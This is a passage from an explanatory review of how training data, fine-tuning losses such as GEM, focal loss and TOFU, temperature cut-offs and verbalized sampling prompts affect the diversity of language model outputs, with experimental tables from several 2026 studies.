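A dataset that represents every opinion should not give every factual claim equal weight. If 3% of people believe a false claim and a developer includes it as one of four candidate responses, training equally on all four would teach the model to repeat the claim far more often than the public does. Varied candidates help developers find out what people prefer, but they don't show how common each belief is.

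Ratings are a poor way to remove such errors. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated that a typical user would choose a response scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but would choose one with a perfect score over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. Majority labels can remove correct answers, because, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes, experts may be outnumbered on difficult tasks. Someone therefore has to check factual claims against evidence, separately from the ratings.

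Agarwal and colleagues avoided part of this problem by sorting the survey's questions before generating text. They kept 41 groups of questions about what people should do or value and dropped 18 about personal habits or perceptions of the world, such as whether elections are fair.

This filter does not remove harmful opinions. If a respondent thought that bribery was justifiable or that men had more right to a job than women, PLURAL includes responses that defend those views. A researcher simulating a national survey would need these responses to represent the country accurately, but a company building a careers adviser would have good reason to exclude them.

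## Changing the loss, the sampling or the prompt

A developer who cannot collect better data can still change how strongly each example affects the model. Someone using a finished commercial model can usually change only the sampling settings or the prompt. All of these changes can make answers more varied, but they tend to do so by making the answers closer to equally likely, without any information about how common each answer is among people.

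### Neglected and forgotten answers

Klypa and Cherednichenko say SFT reduces variety because the model learns too little from rare patterns in the new data and forgets what it learned in pretraining. Suppose answer C makes up 10% of the forum's posts, and the base model can also give an answer D that no post contains. Learning too little from rare patterns would make the model give C less than 10% of the time, and forgetting would make it stop giving D.

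They compare the ordinary training penalty, or loss, with three alternatives. In the formulas below, p is the model's probability for the token in the example, and s is that probability at a temperature β below 1.

- Ordinary loss: −log p
- GEM: −β log s
- Focal loss: −(1 − p)^γ log p
- TOFU: −g β log s, where g = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

Li and colleagues proposed GEM in 2024 to prevent forgetting. Its original formula is more complicated, but Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that this version produces the same updates. Because s exceeds p for a token that is already the most likely, GEM stops raising that token's probability sooner than the ordinary loss does. Focal loss comes from image recognition and addresses neglect. It shrinks the penalty on tokens the model already predicts well, so rare tokens have more influence. This multiplies each ordinary update by g.

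TOFU, short for Tempered Focal, is Klypa and Cherednichenko's combination of the two. It calculates the focal weight g from p and treats g as a fixed number during each update. Multiplying the two formulas directly would base g on s, which is even smaller than p for a rare token, and could give the hardest tokens too much influence.

The table shows how much one example raises its token's raw score when only one other token competes with it. It uses β = 0.7 for GEM, γ = 3 for focal loss, and β = 0.8 and γ = 3 for TOFU.

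| Model's probability for the example's token | Ordinary | GEM | Focal | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

The losses treat a rare token fairly similarly. They differ mainly on examples the model already predicts with 90% confidence, which focal loss and TOFU almost ignore.

This is a drawback when people disagree. The ordinary loss trains the model to give each answer about as often as the forum does. The other losses reduce the influence of examples of common answers, so the model learns a more even split than the forum's.

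| Loss | A | B | C | R against forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.00 |
| GEM | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.82 |
| Focal | 49% | 31% | 20% | 0.70 |
| TOFU | 48% | 31% | 21% | 0.68 |

A model trained to this point with any of the three would produce more varied output than its source. Fine-tuning usually stops well before then, so the extra evenness may only offset sharpening from other causes. How much extra evenness a developer needs depends on the model and the data.

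Some newer losses reduce diversity instead. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) compares GEM with several alternatives, including DFT. DFT multiplies each token's penalty by the model's probability for that token, so examples of rare answers have very little influence. Training on the forum's posts with DFT would keep moving the model towards A until it gave no other answer.

Another option is to reward the model directly for spreading out its probabilities. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* points out that SFT provides no way to check whether the extra variety leads to valid reasoning or just adds noise. In its tests, such a reward spread the probabilities out more but did not increase the number of problems the model solved within 32 attempts. *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that some tokens do not need variety, and that preserving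 it there may reduce accuracy.

### Testing the new losses

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 machine-written instructions and responses. Each model was trained on the data once, then answered every test prompt ten times. The table shows the results for Mistral 12B. Overlap, scored from 0 to 100, measures how many words and phrases the replies to the same prompt share. Another model rated the quality of the replies. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a classifier counted how many of ten replies were meaningfully different.

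| Loss | Overlap | Quality (out of 5) | Different replies out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.7 | 3.8 | |
| Ordinary | 44.5 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Focal | 29.3 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| λ-PR | 2.9 | 2.0 | 9.5 |

The ordinary loss more than tripled the overlap, and TOFU prevented about three-quarters of that increase with a small drop in quality. TOFU's advantage over GEM is mostly in wording. Across the six models, TOFU produced only 0.1 to 0.3 more meaningfully different replies out of ten than GEM, but 1.1 to 1.8 more than the ordinary loss. λ-PR, another loss designed for diversity, produced by far the most varied replies, but they were often too poor to use.

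When the researchers asked ten times for a funny joke, the model trained with the ordinary loss gave the same joke about a chicken at a séance four times and the same joke about atoms three times. The TOFU version repeated itself much less, but some of its new jokes made little sense, such as one in which firefighters fight because they have nine lives.

Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that GEM's success is evidence of forgetting and focal loss's success is evidence of neglect. These gains are weaker evidence for that diagnosis because both losses favour a more even split, as the forum example shows, and so could increase variety even if neither failure had occurred. A better test would train the model on many answers to each question, then check separately whether it kept rare answers from the new data and answers found only in pretraining. Alpaca usually has one response per prompt, so it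 can't be used to measure whether any of these losses brought the model closer to the shares of answers in its source.

On two multiple-choice tests of factual accuracy, every model trained with TOFU scored within about one percentage point of the same model trained with the ordinary loss. But these tests used greedy decoding, so a loss that moves probability to less likely answers could make sampled replies less accurate without affecting these scores.

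The mathematics tests did use sampling, and they show a trade-off. On a set of school problems, TOFU raised the share that Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 16 attempts from 82% to 88%, but the average success rate per attempt fell from 60% to 47%. The researchers sampled the TOFU model at a temperature of 0.3 and the ordinary one at 1, because TOFU's results varied too much between runs at 1. The extra coverage is valuable to someone who can check several answers, but the ordinary loss is better for someone who asks only once.

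Klypa and Cherednichenko report that TOFU did not make models less safe, but their detailed results include some small drops in refusals. On a set of 100 malicious requests, TOFU raised the share of replies that failed to refuse from 54.4% to 56.8% for Qwen-3 and from 49.3% to 52.4% for Phi-4. GEM raised it by about 7 points for each model. On a second set, TOFU lowered the share for Qwen-3 and raised it for Phi-4, by 2 to 3 points each. The other four models complied with most harmful requests whichever loss the researchers used.

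### Why raising the temperature has limits

Raising the temperature needs no training, but it makes mistakes more likely. For example, a model might give one valid word a probability of 90% and nine others 1% each, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over 10,000 words that make no sense in that position.

| Temperature | Favourite word | Nine other valid words | Invalid words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
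| 1.25 | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

Each invalid word is still very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined probability rises quickly with temperature. At a temperature of 1.25, the valid alternatives are about twice as common as before and the invalid words 12 times as common. If every word in a 50-word reply had a 12% chance of being invalid, fewer than one reply in 500 would contain no invalid words.

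In this example, a developer could raise the temperature and discard everything outside the top ten words. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, identify two reasons why such cut-offs often fail. They call the first a failure of order calibration, meaning that some invalid words rank above valid ones. The second is a failure of shape calibration, in which a few valid words get nearly all the probability. (This sense of "calibration" has nothing to do with whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.)

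To study the order, they forced Qwen3.5-35B to continue a story with particular tokens, let it finish the story normally and had a model judge the result. After "In", the 208th most likely token produced the misspelled opening "Ineeded to write a story", which fell below their threshold for validity. The 507th produced a good sentence beginning "Inebriated", and the 508th mixed a Chinese word into an English story. Any probability cut-off low enough to allow "Inebriated" also allows the misspelling. The judge agreed with human labels about 81% of the time, so some of its verdicts will be wrong.

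The losses compound as the text gets longer. If a strict cut-off keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of 20 choices, only about 1% of the valid texts can still be generated. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and in their experiments the trade-off got worse at each of the three consecutive steps they tested. Larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better than smaller ones.

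They also measured how much variety a perfect filter could recover. For the first two tokens of each reply, it allowed only tokens the judge had labelled valid, whatever their rank. The average embedding distance between replies reached 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off and 0.25 with no cut-off. The distances varied a lot between prompts, but the difference suggests that models can give valid replies that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

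When asked for a random US state, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, so the remaining problem was the shape of the distribution. A filter given only the number of valid tokens at each step could produce every state about equally often. Standard cut-offs did worse because they had to estimate that number. A fixed limit of ten tokens, for example, excludes valid tokens when 50 are valid and admits invalid ones when only two are.

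### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt can make variety part of the task. Zhang and colleagues developed verbalized sampling, in which the user asks a model for several responses and a probability for each, to counter the effects of typicality bias. Their standard prompt calls for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution. Another version calls only for responses with probabilities below 10%.

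"Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity" argues that a heavily tuned model gives its most typical joke when asked for one joke, whereas it gives a typical set of jokes and probabilities when asked for a distribution. The jokes in that set can differ from one another even if the model would produce nearly the same set every time. Asking for a distribution works with commercial models because it doesn't require access to their internal probabilities.

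Poems, stories and jokes produced with verbalized sampling were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, measured by embedding distance, as those requested one at a time. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. After preference tuning, Tülu 3 70B kept about 67% of the base model's diversity in poems with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% when asked directly.

Much of the gain may come from asking for several answers, whether or not the prompt mentions probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how similar the two responses in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

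| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list produced more than 90% of the improvement for jokes, but for poems and stories most of the improvement came only when the prompt asked for probabilities.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no consistent benefit from the probabilities when they asked for as many answers as possible. Their score adds up the quality of all the different answers, and a model would need 200 different top-quality answers to score 100. The table shows the scores after 200 answers to each open-ended question.

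| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all the answers you can think of | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| The same, with probabilities | 23.8 | 19.6 |
| Wording based on verbalized sampling, without probabilities | 24.6 | 16.9 |
| The same, with probabilities | 25.5 | 17.5 |

The plain list did best with both models. Adding probabilities made that prompt worse but slightly improved the prompt based on verbalized sampling, so the rest of the wording mattered at least as much as the probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested only two models and asked for every possible answer instead of five. Their results are a good reason to try a plain list first, though they do not rule out a benefit for short sets of poems or stories.

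Later studies also give mixed results. *PopGen* (2026) found that verbalized sampling increased the variety of strategies a model wrote for AI agents. With a version that asked for more strategies over several turns, the strategies became less diverse when the researchers switched to a stronger model. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tested whether models could produce numbers with the right distribution. Asking for lists of 10 or 35 numbers helped Olmo 3 7B but made Llama 3.2 1B worse in nearly every setting.

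Lists also tend to lower the quality of individual answers. For a model chosen at random from the 18 that Liu and colleagues tested, average quality was 4.9 out of 10 when they asked for one answer at a time and 3.7 when they asked for all the answers at once. Quality declined over the course of each list, and on another set of questions, listed answers were about two-thirds shorter. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling produced one-sentence stories unless the prompt specified a length. A user who wants one carefully written story could ask for ten short ideas, choose one and then request the full version.

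### What these methods can recover

All of these methods work best when the model has already learned the missing answers. Liu and colleagues asked Llama 8B and GPT-4o for full lists of answers to simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America. The models covered about 90% of the correct answers within 50 replies. A model that always names the same country may therefore have learned nearly all the others.

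*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) recovers such answers by replacing some of the fine-tuned model's layers with the original pretrained ones. Combining this with verbalized sampling produced more varied answers than verbalized sampling alone in all three model families tested, while most answers remained correct. This suggests that the models contained knowledge that the prompt alone did not elicit.

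If a model never learned a view, a higher temperature is more likely to produce nonsense than a fair statement of it. A prompt that asks for a list may only produce variations on the views the model does know. A user could describe the missing view in the prompt, but would have to know about it first. A model may still be able to give an answer that never appears in several hundred replies, but ordinary users are unlikely to see it.

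Matching each answer's share on the forum is harder. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat all valid replies as equally desirable, so a model would get a perfect diversity score on the forum's question by giving each of the three answers a third of the time. Software that picks at random from a list containing A, B and C once each has the same effect. Equal shares are reasonable for random digits or story ideas, but they would greatly overrepresent the forum's minority views.

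When a more even split brings a model closer to the public, that may be luck. TOFU's balance point of 48/31/21 is 8 percentage points from the public's 40/35/25 in total variation, while the forum's own shares are 30 points away. But if the public's shares were 90/7/3, TOFU would increase the gap from 20 points to 42.

In principle, the probabilities in verbalized sampling could give each answer its proper weight. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the average probabilities were close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text (KL divergence 0.12). But how often people write about California differs from its share of the population and from how often people would name it when asked for a state.

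One experiment compared the method with human behaviour by having models play people deciding how much to give to a children's charity after a conversation with a persuader. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants, and GPT-4.1 with this prompt did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on 739 human conversations. The prompt contained no data on what people had donated, so the model must have drawn on what it had already learned about such situations. The researchers could confirm the match only because they had records of the real donations.
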